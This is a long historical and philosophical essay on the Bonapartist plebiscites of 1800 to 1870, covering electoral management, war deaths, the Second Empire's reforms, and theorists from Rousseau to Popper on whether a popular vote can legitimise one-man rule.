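Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it model suggests that a ruler can gain only limited power through small steps alone. Once he has as much power as the median voter wants, voters will reject a proposal for more, provided that a no vote preserves the status quo and their preferences have not changed.

Ratification after the fact removed the first of those conditions, because a no vote could not simply restore the previous arrangement. A man who would have refused to create an emperor in April 1804 could vote that summer only on the succession, because the emperor already existed.

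Each grant of power also created a problem that the next one seemed to solve. A consul with a ten-year term and two colleagues could have died without causing a disaster. By 1804 nearly everything depended on Napoleon, and the police had just uncovered a royalist plot against him. Lucien's argument about the fate of thirty million people was much stronger than in 1800 because his brother had since taken more power. Hereditary rule seemed to solve the problem by making assassination pointless.

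The Senate made many of the decisions between plebiscites. Velley cites a count of 107 senatus-consultes from 1801 onwards, 17 of them on conscription. Napoleon held three plebiscites in the same period. Miot de Mélito, who served Napoleon as an official, wrote in his memoirs that the Senate's ruling of January 1801 was the origin of a power that turned a democratic republic into an absolute monarchy "by imperceptible gradations". He wrote with hindsight, which may make the stages look more orderly than they were. Napoleon had to improvise in 1802, when the Senate offered him less than he wanted. But he could accumulate power without a master plan because he kept every gain, and no later plebiscite gave voters a chance to reverse one.

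### Did voters know what they were choosing?

A Bonapartist could answer that the questions were clear enough. "Consul for life" is plain language, and everyone voting in November 1852 would have understood what a hereditary empire was. Voters had also lived under the new constitution for most of that year. Even in December 1851, as Anceau notes, Louis-Napoleon promised institutions modelled on those of 1799, and most people knew that the Consulate had ended in an empire.

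This is a good answer to the claim that the French became subjects of an emperor without noticing, but a weaker defence of the powers themselves. By November 1852 Louis-Napoleon already commanded the army, chose most of the senators and had the sole right to propose laws, and about nine years of his term remained. He would have kept all of this after a no vote. The vote decided his title and what would happen after his death.

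A no vote in 1852 would have left a working government in place, so voters who mainly feared disorder had less reason to fear refusal than they had a year earlier. To the extent that the figures can be trusted, the 1852 yes vote is therefore better evidence of what people wanted, but on a smaller question. A man who was happy to have an emperor but wanted deputies who could propose laws could not say so on his ballot.

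## Did the rulers keep their promises, and could voters remove them?

Both Napoleons largely kept their promises of order but broke their promises of peace. Voters had no lawful way to remove them. No Bonaparte lost a plebiscite, and each empire collapsed after a military defeat. Voters had some influence under Napoleon III, because opposition gains in ordinary elections pushed him to share power. Historians still argue about how far this power-sharing might have gone if France had not gone to war in 1870.

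### What the first Napoleon delivered

When Bonaparte presented his constitution in December 1799, he promised strong and stable government, property, equality and liberty, and he announced that the Revolution was over. He restored order quickly. Most of the royalist rebels in the west made peace in the first months of 1800, and from 1801 special courts without juries tried brigands. His officials took over the assessment of taxes from local authorities, who had been slow to do it. The Bank of France opened in 1800, and the franc he introduced in 1803 kept the same gold content until the First World War.

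The Civil Code of March 1804 replaced a patchwork of regional customs with one body of private law. It treated men as equal before the law and protected people who had bought land confiscated during the Revolution. The Bourbons left the Code largely in place when they returned to power. According to UNJF's *Droit constitutionnel 1*, a French law course, Louis XVIII's Charter of 1814 also kept legal equality and the property that people had acquired since the Revolution.

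Equality had narrow limits. The Code required a wife to obey her husband and barred her from selling her own property without his consent. In May 1802, ten days after Bonaparte ordered the vote on the life consulate, a new law kept slavery in the colonies that Britain was handing back.

Napoleon most clearly broke his promise of liberty. In 1800 the consuls cut the number of political newspapers in Paris to 13, and by 1811 there were four. In 1807 he abolished the Tribunate, the only assembly that could debate his laws in public. Three years later he set up state prisons where the government could hold people without trial.

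Peace with Britain, which had probably done more than anything else to raise the vote of 1802, lasted less than fourteen months. Britain declared war in May 1803, after breaking its promise to give up Malta. Bonaparte had given Britain reasons to distrust him by annexing Piedmont and sending troops into Switzerland. Later wars were more clearly his own choice, above all the invasions of Spain in 1808 and Russia in 1812. Alan Forrest concludes in his *General Introduction* to a Cambridge history of the Napoleonic Wars that no amount of revisionism can absolve Napoleon of much of the responsibility for the years of conflict and the deaths.

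### How many Frenchmen died

Participants at a Paris conference in October 2022 settled on an estimate of 800,000 to 1 million French military deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, out of about 2.2 million men called up, according to *Straty osobowe armii francuskiej w czasie wojen napoleońskich* (Turos 2026), a review of two centuries of figures. Nineteenth-century writers often put the deaths at 1.7 million.

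The estimate rests mainly on regimental registers, which recorded what became of each soldier. In 1972 Jacques Houdaille sampled one entry in 500. *Bilan humain des guerres napoléoniennes* (Fondation Napoléon, 2020) reports that he found 439,000 certain deaths and 706,000 men whose fate was not recorded. He thought 300,000 to 350,000 of these missing men had gone home without being recorded. That leaves about 800,000 to 850,000 dead, somewhat fewer than Fondation Napoléon's total of 900,000 to 1 million.

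Sokolov (2019), in *The French Military Losses During the Wars of the First Empire*, checked Houdaille's result against a separate sample of 8,431 service records. The entries were often vague. A man "struck off for long absence in hospital" might have died, deserted or joined another regiment. Sokolov concluded that about 45 per cent of the men who served never came back, or somewhat more than 800,000 of 1.8 million Frenchmen, and that including foreign units would bring the total to about 900,000. Wilkin (2018), in *Only about a 30 per cent of all fatalities occurred in combat*, also puts the share at about 45 per cent. Most of the dead died of disease, hunger and exhaustion. Sokolov thinks no more than 150,000 to 200,000 fell in battle or died of wounds.

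About half of the deaths came between 1812 and 1814, according to Fondation Napoléon. Nearly all of these men died after the plebiscite of 1804, and Napoleon did not put his rule to another vote until 1815. From 1805 the Senate voted the levies of conscripts. The other assembly, the Legislative Body, protested at the end of 1813, when a committee called for peace and guarantees of liberty. Napoleon sent the deputies home. According to reports of his speech to them on 1 January 1814, he said that he alone represented the people.

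### "The Empire means peace"

In October 1852, six weeks before the vote on the Empire, Louis-Napoleon told an audience in Bordeaux that "the Empire means peace". He said the conquests he had in mind were roads, harbours, canals and railways.

He kept the economic half of that promise. France had under 4,000 kilometres of railway when he seized power and more than 16,000 when he fell. New banks lent to industry, and the prefect Georges-Eugène Haussmann rebuilt much of Paris, with cleaner water, street lighting, parks and boulevards. Republicans accused Haussmann of corruption, and the works were enormously expensive. According to Rhoden, historians after 1945 came to attribute much of the growth to the government's decisions, especially to expand credit and build railways and ports. Other countries were booming too, so Napoleon III was not responsible for all of the growth, but his government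 promoted investment more than the previous one had.

Workers gained the right to strike in May 1864, when a law ended the ban on joint action to raise wages. Strikers could still go to prison for threats or violence, and trade unions remained illegal, although the government increasingly tolerated them. In 1869 soldiers fired on crowds during miners' strikes at La Ricamarie and Aubin and killed more than a dozen people each time.

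Napoleon III broke his promise of peace seventeen months after making it. In March 1854 France joined Britain in the Crimean War against Russia, in which about 95,000 French soldiers died, most of them from disease. In 1859 he fought Austria in northern Italy on behalf of Italian nationalists and won within a few months. From 1862 he tried to make an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, emperor of Mexico. The French army left after five years, and the Mexicans shot Maximilian. In the war with Prussia in 1870 and 1871, roughly 140,000 French people died, and France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine.

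Rhoden reports that most historians no longer regard Napoleon III as a simple warmonger. The old charge that he plotted the Crimean War has been discredited, and he seems to have sincerely supported national self-determination in Italy. This matters more for judging his character than for judging whether he kept his promise of peace. He did not ask voters about a war in any of his three plebiscites, and the constitution let him declare one without consulting the chamber.

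### Answerable to the people, when he chose

Defenders of the Second Empire could argue that Louis-Napoleon was always answerable. Article 5 of the constitution of 1852 made the head of state responsible to the French people, "to whom he always has the right to appeal". Louis-Napoleon had complained that the kings before him hid behind their ministers, and said that he would answer in person.

Only the emperor had the right to appeal to the people. Voters could not call a plebiscite, choose its date or suggest a question, and no article of the constitution required him to resign if he lost one. A ruler with that freedom will usually ask when he expects to win. Napoleon III held plebiscites in 1851 and 1852, while his opponents were in prison or in exile, and then none for almost eighteen years. He did not ask voters to judge him after the losses in the Crimea or the failure in Mexico. The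 Bonapartes' seven victories in seven plebiscites are therefore much weaker evidence of how popular they were in an average year than seven wins in elections at fixed dates would be.

Under the Second Empire, French men voted for the Legislative Body, which had to be elected at least every six years. These elections were the closest thing to a regular test of the government, which took care to control them.

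### Official candidates

Louis-Napoleon had reason to want an obedient chamber. The last Assembly had refused to let him stand again, which helped to cause the coup. He also needed a triumph in the elections of February 1852 to ease the way to the Empire, as the history magazine *Napoléon III* (2022) points out.

Napoleon III used official candidates to steer legislative elections. In each constituency the prefect chose a man and told voters that he was the emperor's choice. The candidate's posters used white paper, which the law reserved for official notices. Mayors, whom the government appointed, delivered his ballots with the voters' cards and often explained how to use them. An opponent had to find a printer willing to take the risk and then hand out his own ballots across a large constituency. From 1858 he also had to sign an oath of loyalty to the emperor before he could stand. The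 government drew constituency boundaries by decree, and could split a hostile town and attach the pieces to the surrounding countryside.

Those boundaries affected elections in Metz, a fortress town in the eastern department of the Moselle. According to Lentz, in *Le plébiscite du 8 mai 1870 en Moselle*, the official candidate won in 1863 by about 17,000 votes to 12,000, but only because of the rural vote. In a by-election in 1868 the official candidate barely won, and the town itself voted for the opposition for the first time. The Moselle was one of the calmer departments, where the prefect seldom needed to use all the methods available to him.

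The system of official backing weakened gradually. Almost nobody won without that backing in 1852, but five republicans won seats in 1857. The opposition vote rose fast in the 1860s.

| Election | Votes for government candidates | Votes for the opposition | Opposition share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1857 | about 5.5 million | about 0.7 million | 11% |
| 1863 | about 5.3 million | about 2.0 million | 27% |
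| 1869 | about 4.4 million | about 3.4 million | 43% |

These totals combine republicans, royalists and liberals who had little in common except their dislike of official candidates, so 43 per cent is not the share of voters who wanted a republic. Many Catholics had turned against the government after 1859 because the war in Italy cost the Pope most of his territory. Manufacturers resented the trade treaty with Britain.

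In 1869 the opposition won 43 per cent of the votes but only about a quarter of the seats. Lentz counts 216 of the 292 deputies as broadly favourable to the government. But about 100 of these were liberal Bonapartists, who wanted to keep the emperor but reduce his powers, so fewer than 120 deputies supported the regime as it was.

### The emperor gives ground

Napoleon III had begun to relax his control before the opposition grew strong. A Senate act of December 1852, which Consulta Online's *Sénatus-consulte du 25 décembre 1852* reproduces, had given him the right to grant amnesties, and in August 1859 he used it to let the exiles of the coup come home. Victor Hugo refused, saying he would return when liberty did. In 1860 deputies gained the right to debate the government's policy each year, and newspapers could print full accounts of what they said. In 1861 the chamber regained some control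 over the budget. Two laws of 1868 made it easier to start a newspaper and to hold a public meeting.

The election of 1869 sped up reform. That July more than a hundred deputies signed a demand for ministers who would answer to the chamber, and in September the Senate gave deputies the right to propose laws. In January 1870 the emperor appointed a new ministry under Émile Ollivier. *Histoire de France de 1870 à 1873*, an older French history, notes that Ollivier formed it by the rules of the parliamentary system, contrary to imperial practice. Ollivier was an unlikely choice, since the government had banished his father after the coup of 1851 and he had been one of the five republicans elected in 1857.

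### The plebiscite of May 1870

On 20 April 1870 the Senate passed an act that made ministers responsible and turned the Senate itself into a second law-making chamber. Making ministers responsible changed one of the five "bases" that voters had approved in 1851, so there was a good legal case for a popular vote. Napoleon III also wanted a large yes vote to recover the political ground he had lost in 1869. Two of Ollivier's ministers resigned because they feared that a ruler who could appeal directly to the people would never really depend on parliament.

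Voters had to say whether they approved the liberal reforms since 1860 and ratified the new act. The ministers explained the vote to all state officials in a letter of 24 April, which Lentz quotes. They wrote that to vote yes was to vote for liberty, and that the emperor, relying on his earlier eight million votes, was not putting the Empire itself up for discussion. Yet they also asked for a yes to secure the dynasty, so that on the throne, as in the humblest home, the son could succeed his father in peace.

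The government had far more means to campaign than its opponents. Officials sent each voter ballot papers and a proclamation from the emperor, but delivered nothing for the opposition. In the Moselle, the prefect received 50,000 small copies of the proclamation and had more printed locally, many of them in French and German. He told schoolteachers, who usually doubled as town clerks, to discourage abstention. The bishop of Metz asked his clergy to support a yes vote, from the pulpit if necessary. The interior minister suggested that the prefect spread rumours of a plot against the emperor's life.

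Even so, this vote was much freer than the 1851 one. Nobody was under martial law, and opponents could organise. In Metz a democratic committee filled most of the town's theatre for a public meeting on 1 May and handed out some 19,000 leaflets. The public prosecutor repeatedly asked to seize the leaflets, but the prefect kept putting him off because he thought the opposition was acting legally and had little chance of winning. The prefect did seize one newspaper for printing a fake proclamation by the emperor.

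Some Parisians thought the reforms were a trick. Huet found several ballots that quoted Virgil's line about the Trojan horse, which expresses fear of Greeks even when they bring gifts. Another voter drew a carrot in colour and titled it "plebiscite of 1870".

### Who voted no

Napoleon III won by 7,358,786 votes to 1,571,939 in the figures Lentz uses, which are slightly higher than the first official totals. Yes votes made up 82.4 per cent of valid votes and came from 67.3 per cent of registered voters. Bluche's adherence index is about 53, compared with about 68 in the far less free vote of 1851.

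Most large cities voted no, including Paris (by about 184,000 to 138,000), Lyon, Marseille, Bordeaux and Toulouse. In the Moselle, the yes won 85 per cent of valid votes, but the town of Metz voted no by 4,654 to 3,855. The yes had lost about 12,000 votes in the department since 1852. As a share of registered voters, it fell furthest in the districts of Metz and Briey, where the opposition had campaigned hardest among workers and clerks. In the German-speaking district of Sarreguemines, the yes vote rose, which Lentz attributes to the influence of the Church and fear of Prussia.

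The soldiers' vote worried the government most. In 1870 around 50,000 men in the army and navy voted no and roughly 300,000 voted yes. About one in seven therefore voted no, up only slightly from nearly one in eight in December 1851. Opposition had grown more among civilians, so soldiers, who were more likely than other men to vote no in 1851, were less likely to do so by 1870.

Lentz points out that the left rejected this liberal reform and the most reactionary voters approved it by a wide margin. Many conservatives were voting for the emperor and against revolution, and had little interest in ministerial responsibility. So the 7.36 million yes votes are good evidence that most men preferred the Empire to the upheaval they expected without it, but we can learn little from them about what those men thought of the reforms. The republican leader Léon Gambetta reportedly admitted that the Empire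 was stronger than ever.

### How both empires fell

The Empire lasted less than four months after that vote. In July 1870 France and Prussia quarrelled over whether a Prussian prince should become king of Spain, and the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, published an edited telegram that made the quarrel sound like an insult to France. The Legislative Body approved funds for war by 245 votes to 10, and France declared war on 19 July. On 2 September Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan with 84,000 men.

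The news reached Paris the next day. According to *France since 1870*, National Guardsmen headed a crowd that forced its way into the Legislative Body on 4 September, and revolutionaries seized the president's chair to declare a republic from it. The moderate republican Jules Favre, who wanted the chamber cleared, persuaded the crowd to go to the Town Hall instead and led the way with his fellow republican Jules Ferry. Nobody mounted a serious defence of the Empire. In February 1871 voters elected a new National Assembly in which only about 20 of more than 600 members were Bonapartists, and in March it formally confirmed the emperor's removal.

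About 100 Bonapartists won seats in 1877, after the shock of defeat had faded, so some of the loyalty behind the yes votes of May had been real. But loyalty of this kind did not survive a lost war, and a plebiscite held in peacetime did not reveal that weakness.

Napoleon I fell in much the same way. Allied armies entered Paris on 31 March 1814. The Senate, which he had filled with his own men, set up a provisional government under his former foreign minister Talleyrand, and on 2 April it voted to depose him. The senators accused him of raising taxes without a law, censoring the press and breaking his bond with the French people. The charges were largely fair, but the senators had spent thirteen years helping him override the constitution and had approved his conscription. Foreign troops were already in the capital when the Senate acted, and fewer than half of the senators took part.

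On 6 April the Senate adopted a constitution that called Louis XVIII to the throne and guaranteed the senators' own seats and incomes. It was to go to the people for acceptance, but they never voted on it. Louis rejected the text and issued his Charter as a gift from the king. According to UNJF, he avoided the word "constitution" because it recalled the Revolution too strongly. The French therefore had no vote on removing Napoleon, whom they had approved three times, or on replacing him with Louis.

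In 1815 an elected body played a part in Napoleon's fall. Three days after Waterloo the new Chamber of Representatives, which his own Additional Act had created, declared that anyone who tried to dissolve it would be a traitor. Lafayette, who had voted no to the life consulate in 1802, proposed the motion. Napoleon abdicated the next day. This is the closest that the voters' representatives came to removing a ruler under either empire, and they could do it only because he had lost his army.

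### Was the Second Empire reforming itself?

The Second Empire's last decade is the best case for the Bonapartist system. Napoleon III had more power in 1852 than any French king of the century, and by 1870 he had given up much of it without a revolution. Opponents gained votes, the emperor made concessions, and a former republican became his chief minister. Rhoden describes how historians since Theodore Zeldin in the 1950s have taken these reforms seriously. Sudhir Hazareesingh, a leading recent writer on the period, argues that the Empire was not destined to collapse and was no more contradictory than other regimes that faced the same problems. On this view, the war cut short a transition to something like a constitutional monarchy.

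Napoleon III's reforms were real, and they are a strong argument that one-man rule by plebiscite can loosen. Most of them came without a plebiscite. The pressure came from legislative elections with rival candidates and a fixed timetable, of a kind the first Napoleon had not allowed. An emperor who relied on plebiscites alone would have learned much later, if at all, that he had lost support.

The war is harder to fit into the argument. Rhoden notes that historians have moved away from blaming Napoleon III alone. He opposed fighting without allies, while the Paris press and opposition politicians demanded a hard line. The reforms had made the government more responsive to both, which may be part of the reason it went to war. But some of the loudest supporters of war were authoritarian Bonapartists who hoped that a victory would reverse the reforms. The emperor also still had the legal power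 to refuse.

The reforms also do not show that voters were about to gain the power to remove the emperor. Under the constitution that followed the vote of May 1870, he was still responsible to the people, and he still decided when to consult them. Only the people could amend the constitution, and only when he proposed it. If there had been no war, a republican majority elected in 1875 could have blocked his budget and brought down his ministers, but it would have needed his permission to ask voters whether they still wanted an emperor.

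## Can a vote make one-man rule legitimate?

A vote can probably give one man a right to govern, but only for stated purposes, and only if people are free to refuse him when they vote and to remove him afterwards. None of the Napoleonic plebiscites met all these conditions. Thomas Hobbes, Max Weber and Carl Schmitt each gave reasons to think the conditions are too strict, but their arguments explain why people obey a ruler better than they justify denying voters the chance to change their minds.

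### The Bonapartist argument

In December 1848 Louis-Napoleon took an oath to a constitution whose Article 68 treated any president who dissolved the Assembly as guilty of high treason, removed him from office at once and told citizens to refuse him obedience. On a strict reading, the man who held the vote of December 1851 was no longer president. His supporters needed an argument that a popular vote could put this right, and it went as follows:

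1. The French people are sovereign.
2. A sovereign people may change any law, including its constitution.
3. In December 1851 the people said yes to Louis-Napoleon.
4. Therefore their yes cured his breach of the constitution.

Louis-Napoleon claimed that the vote had absolved him, saying he had left legality only to return to right. Legality means keeping to existing law. Legitimacy, which he was claiming, means a right to rule that people ought to respect, and a government can have either without the other.

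Republicans could not reject the plebiscite of 1851 simply by saying that Louis-Napoleon had broken the law. Their own Republic had begun in February 1848, when a Paris crowd drove out the king, and they believed that the election of a constituent assembly that April had made it legitimate. They therefore had to explain why a vote could legitimize a government that began with a crowd's revolt but not one that began with an army coup.

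Louis-Napoleon also used a weaker argument. In his proclamation of 2 December he described the votes he won in 1848, which he rounded up to six million, as a protest against the constitution. But those votes had elected him to an office that the constitution created and limited to a single four-year term, so it is hard to read them as votes against the constitution.

Louis-Napoleon had set out his theory of government twelve years before the coup, in *Des idées napoléoniennes* ("Napoleonic Ideas", 1839). He wrote that his uncle's idea was to reconcile order with liberty, and the rights of the people with the principle of authority. He argued that in a government with a democratic base, the head of state alone holds the power to govern, and the people direct their love or hatred straight at him. French revolutionaries had mostly seen popular sovereignty as a reason to keep the executive weak,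 but Louis-Napoleon saw it as a reason to have a strong one.

### Troplong and the Roman precedent

Raymond-Théodore Troplong, the Empire's leading jurist, linked the argument to Rome. According to *Biographie expliquée de Raymond-Théodore Troplong* (1999), he made his name with commentaries on the Civil Code and belonged to the small group that drafted the constitution of January 1852. He later presided over both the Senate and the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases. In his November 1852 report to the Senate on restoring the Empire, he argued that the Republic was virtually contained in the Empire because the people had expressly delegated their power to the emperor.

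His model was the *lex regia*, or royal law, by which the Roman people were said to have transferred their power to the emperor. In the early third century, the jurist Ulpian wrote that the emperor's decisions have the force of law because the people give him all their power through this law. Part of one such law survives on a bronze tablet from AD 69 or 70, when the general Vespasian had just won a civil war. It lets him do whatever he thinks is in the state's interest, and it makes all his earlier acts as valid as if the people had ordered them. Louis-Napoleon needed the same kind of after-the-fact ratification almost eighteen centuries later.

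Roman law did not settle whether the people could take their power back, and medieval lawyers in Bologna argued about it for generations. Irnerius held that the people had transferred their power for good, while Hugolinus thought they had only made the emperor their agent and kept the power themselves. In the 1340s the Roman popular leader Cola di Rienzo put Vespasian's tablet on public display to prove that emperors owed their power to the people of Rome. The Roman precedent supports Troplong's claim that a ruler's power can come from the people, but it does not settle whether he may keep it against their will.

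From the mid-nineteenth century, writers called this kind of rule Caesarism. Prutsch (2020), in *Caesarism in the Post-Revolutionary Age*, counts missing or powerless representative bodies among its features. He treats it as a product of the revolutionary age, when the people had replaced royal descent as the main source of a ruler's legitimacy.

Caesarism had serious admirers outside France. Philipp Anton von Segesser, a Swiss Catholic statesman, praised Napoleon III's "democratic monarchy" as the form of government best suited to the century. Theodor Mommsen, the historian of Rome, admired Julius Caesar so openly that readers took him for a supporter of modern Caesarism. In the second edition of his history he protested that Caesar's rule had been legitimate only because of Rome's condition, and that the same kind of rule elsewhere was usurpation. The republican philosopher Jules Barni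 replied to the Bonapartists in 1868 that democracy meant freedom in equality, while they were offering equality in servitude.

Rousselier (2005) attributes much of the Empire's reputation as an unchecked personal monarchy to lawyers who read the constitution of 1852 literally. Prutsch adds that Napoleon III never restricted universal male suffrage. Both points are fair, but they concern how the Empire worked once it existed, so they do little to show that the vote of 1851 made the coup legitimate.

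### Can a people give its sovereignty away?

According to Troplong's biography, he called Rousseau a "morose sophist". He had good reason to dislike him, because Rousseau accepted that the people are sovereign but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau defined sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, the will that citizens share for their common good. He argued that people can hand over power but not their will. A man can say that he wants what his ruler wants today, but he cannot promise to want whatever his ruler will want tomorrow, because nobody can bind his own will in advance. Rousseau concluded that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people and becomes a crowd ruled by a master.

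Rousseau separated the sovereign, which makes the laws, from the government, which carries them out, and he allowed the people to commission a monarch to govern as long as they could take the commission back. He also held that whoever drafts the laws must have no right to enact them, and that the people could not give up that right even if they wanted to. The vote of December 1851 asked the French to give it up, since Louis-Napoleon both wrote the new constitution and put it into force.

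Rousseau wanted regular votes on the government. He proposed assemblies on fixed dates, which no ruler could cancel. Each would open with two questions, whether the people wanted to keep the present form of government and whether they wanted to leave it in the hands of the men now running it. Napoleon III's constitution also let the people judge their ruler, but he chose the date and the question.

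The liberal writer Benjamin Constant thought Rousseau had left a more dangerous idea in place, that the people's power is unlimited. In *Principles of Politics* (1815) he argued that no one should have unlimited power, whether king, assembly or people. If the people's authority has no limits, then neither does the authority of anyone who persuades the public that he speaks for them. Constant held that sovereignty stops where a person's private independence begins, and that some acts are illegitimate even if a majority approves them. This denies the Bonapartist premise that a sovereign people may change any law, and it means that seven million votes could not justify imprisoning men without trial.

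In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. We normally respect a person's choices because we value his freedom, but this choice ends his freedom, so that reason is gone. The same objection seems to apply to a vote to give up all future votes.

The comparison with a slave contract is imperfect, because men who voted for an emperor in 1852 could still marry, trade, worship and move house, which a slave could not. Mill's reasoning therefore applies only to the part of the choice that they couldn't undo. But the vote was worse than a slave contract in one way, because each voter was also giving away his neighbour's say. The first Napoleon's Civil Code set a similar limit on labour contracts. Its Article 1780, adopted in 1804, two years after French voters made him consul for life, allowed a man to hire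 out his services only for a fixed time or a particular job, so nobody could bind himself to a master for life.

A Bonapartist might answer that none of this matters if the ruler governs well. Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even if a good despot knew everything and chose wisely, his subjects would have no reason to think about public questions, since their opinions would change nothing, and in time they would lose the ability. He accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator used it to remove whatever was keeping the nation from freedom. The Second Empire can partly claim this defence because of its reforms in the 1860s, but Louis-Napoleon had replaced his ten-year term with hereditary rule within a year.

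### Hobbes and the case for obedience

Hobbes gives the strongest reason to think that a vote can create a permanent ruler. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined people with no government, living in constant fear of one another. To escape this, they all agree with one another to authorise one man or assembly, and to treat whatever the sovereign does as their own act. The sovereign is not a party to this agreement, so he cannot break it. Subjects can't accuse him of injustice either, because they would be accusing themselves.

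Hobbes had also addressed some of the objections usually raised against the plebiscites. He thought consent given out of fear still counts, because people always set up governments out of fear, either of each other or of a conqueror. He held that anyone who joins the assembly that chooses a sovereign has agreed to accept the majority's choice, and that the others may justly destroy a dissenter who then refuses to submit.

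Hobbes thought that dividing sovereign power led to civil war, so he would have expected the trouble of 1851. The constitution of 1848 gave both the president and the Assembly a popular mandate but no good way to settle a dispute between them. A frightened landowner who voted yes to end the deadlock was reasoning much as Hobbes recommends.

But Hobbes's argument can't support the Bonapartist case in particular, because in *Leviathan* a conqueror who spares the defeated has the same rights as a sovereign chosen by the people. The plebiscite would therefore have added nothing to the coup. The same argument would also have made the Convention legitimate, along with every other government that kept order. Hobbes also held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, so he could hardly have blamed the Parisians who abandoned Napoleon III two days after Sedan.

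### What counts as saying yes?

In *The Spirit of Conquest and Usurpation* (1814), Constant explained why a man who takes power by force wants people's votes. An established king can leave his subjects in silence because habit supports him. A usurper lacks that support, so he needs his subjects to declare their approval, and he pursues them into their private thoughts to get it. Constant concluded that despotism leaves a man the right to be silent, while usurpation forces him to lie. The open registers of 1802 and 1804 fit this well, though people could and did abstain. In 1815 Constant agreed to help Napoleon and drafted most of the Additional Act.

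Victor Hugo accepted that voters could judge a ruler, but argued that they had not really done so in December 1851. In *Napoleon the Little* (1852) he named three conditions for a valid vote: the voters must be free, they must be informed, and the count must be honest. He held that a vote missing any of these was void, and he thought this one lacked all three. Alexis de Tocqueville took a similar view in a letter to the London *Times*, which Prutsch quotes. He wrote that the government was asking the people's opinion while suppressing public discussion and "even the knowledge of the facts".

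Hugo's second argument doesn't depend on how the vote went. He thought moral truths were like those of arithmetic, so seven and a half million voters could no more make a crime innocent than make two and two equal five. This is a good objection to the claim that the vote "absolved" Louis-Napoleon, because a majority cannot decide whether he was guilty of shooting passers-by on the boulevards. It is a weaker objection to his right to govern because, unlike a sum, who should hold an office depends at least partly on what people want.

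The fullest list of conditions came from Francis Lieber, a German-born jurist working in the United States. Lieber, in *On Civil Liberty and Self-Government*, which he published in 1853, set out seven requirements for a yes-or-no vote on a ruler or a basic law:

- The people have time to discuss the question, with a free press and a neutral army.
- Well-organised institutions run the vote in small districts.
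- The election officials are independent of the government, which must not recommend an answer.
- Government officials can't touch the returns.
- People can believe that the ruler would accept defeat.
- There are really two things to choose between.
- The ruler isn't trying to profit from his own crime.

Lieber thought a vote that did not meet all of these conditions was worthless. He told readers who found it ridiculous to require two options that a dinner invitation also assumes there will be something to eat. He also distinguished public opinion, which forms slowly through argument, from general opinion, which may be only momentary panic or gratitude.

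One of his tests doesn't suit France. He concluded from his election statistics that a turnout of three quarters in a large electorate showed great excitement. By that test, the turnout of just over four fifths in December 1851 looks suspicious, but turnout had been about as high in April 1848, when voters chose between rival candidates.

### Can a later yes cure an earlier wrong?

The best argument that a vote could make the coup legitimate comes from private law. Under Article 1998 of the Civil Code, a man whose agent had exceeded his instructions could ratify what the agent had done, and was then bound by it. But consent given through error, violence or fraud was invalid under the Code, and Article 2004 let a man dismiss his agent whenever he liked. Under those rules, the French could have ratified the coup in December 1851 only by a free vote, and could have dismissed Louis-Napoleon at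 any time afterwards.

Lieber tested whether a vote could make one-man rule legitimate with a hypothetical case. He imagined that Oliver Cromwell had won an overwhelming vote in 1655, just after putting the country under major-generals with absolute power. Lieber was sure that no English or American reader would think the vote had added anything to Cromwell's right to rule, and that a larger majority would only be stronger proof of how hard the major-generals had worked to produce it. This argument is persuasive about votes that an army supervises, but less so about the 1870 plebiscite, when nobody was under martial law.

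Lieber's rule against profiting from one's own crime goes too far. Applied strictly, it would prevent any people from approving a government that began illegally, and the Republic of 1848 would be as illegitimate as the Empire. The two differ in the choice they gave voters. In April 1848 men chose among many candidates after weeks of open argument, and the radicals who had led the crowd did badly. In December 1851 they could not vote for a rival to Louis-Napoleon, because his question did not offer one.

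### Weber, Schmitt and the chosen leader

Weber, the German sociologist, used "legitimacy" differently. He wanted to know why people accept a ruler's orders, and the three main grounds he found were law, tradition, and charisma, which is the belief that a leader has extraordinary gifts. He thought that in a plebiscite, followers profess their faith in such a leader, and the regime presents that faith as the source of his power. Weber knew that this consent might be only a formality. In the study of Brumaire that Jourdan reviews, Patrice Gueniffey follows Weber and finds charismatic legitimacy in Bonaparte's rule, while Tocqueville called the same regime illegitimate. They can both be right, because Gueniffey describes what people believed and Tocqueville judges whether the ruler had a right to their obedience.

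Jourdan thinks the coup of 1799 could be legitimate only in retrospect. On this view, Bonaparte's record as consul justified his rule, and the vote of 1800 came too early to measure that record. But performance is a poor foundation for a dynasty, since Gueniffey himself admits that genius is rarely hereditary.

In 1919 Weber called for Germans to elect their president directly, because he feared that party officials would otherwise produce a parliament without leaders. But he wanted the president to work alongside a strong parliament, partly so that the country could remove him peacefully once he lost the people's trust. He added that a president who tampered with the laws should expect the gallows. Bonapartists could use Weber's account of why people follow such a leader, but their constitutions left out the safeguards he wanted.

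Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, went much further. In a work of 1923, which Prutsch quotes, he argued that if democracy lets several hundred representatives decide in the people's name, "a single trusted representative" can do so too, and an "antiparliamentary Caesarism" would still be democratic. He thought that a people expresses its will most naturally by acclamation, as a crowd shouting yes or no, and that a secret ballot only adds up the private opinions of isolated individuals. In 1932 he wrote that the people cannot deliberate or govern and can only answer, so someone in authority has to ask the question.

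Schmitt's account describes the Napoleonic plebiscites fairly accurately, and it exposes a weakness in the usual defence of parliaments, which also govern people who never agreed to each law. But unlike a single ruler, several hundred deputies can include members of the opposition. Deputies also face another election, while Schmitt's trusted representative decides when to ask people whether they still trust him.

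### When a majority votes to end majority rule

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper discussed the old puzzle of a majority that votes for a tyrant. A believer in majority rule must accept the tyrant, because the majority chose him, and must also oppose him, because he ends majority rule. Popper traced the puzzle back to Plato and blamed it on asking who should rule. He thought it better to ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. For him, the important difference between governments was whether people could remove them without bloodshed.

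Popper argued that a vote deserves respect as part of a system that lets people correct their mistakes. He thought a majority that destroys that system loses its claim to obedience, though he added that no arrangement can guarantee a majority won't do so. By 1870 the Second Empire met his standard for its ministers but not for its emperor.

Popper's principle doesn't forbid an emperor. If most French men wanted one in 1852, they could have had one and kept a way to dismiss him. This is a reply to the objection that Popper overrules the people for their own good, which can seem arrogant.

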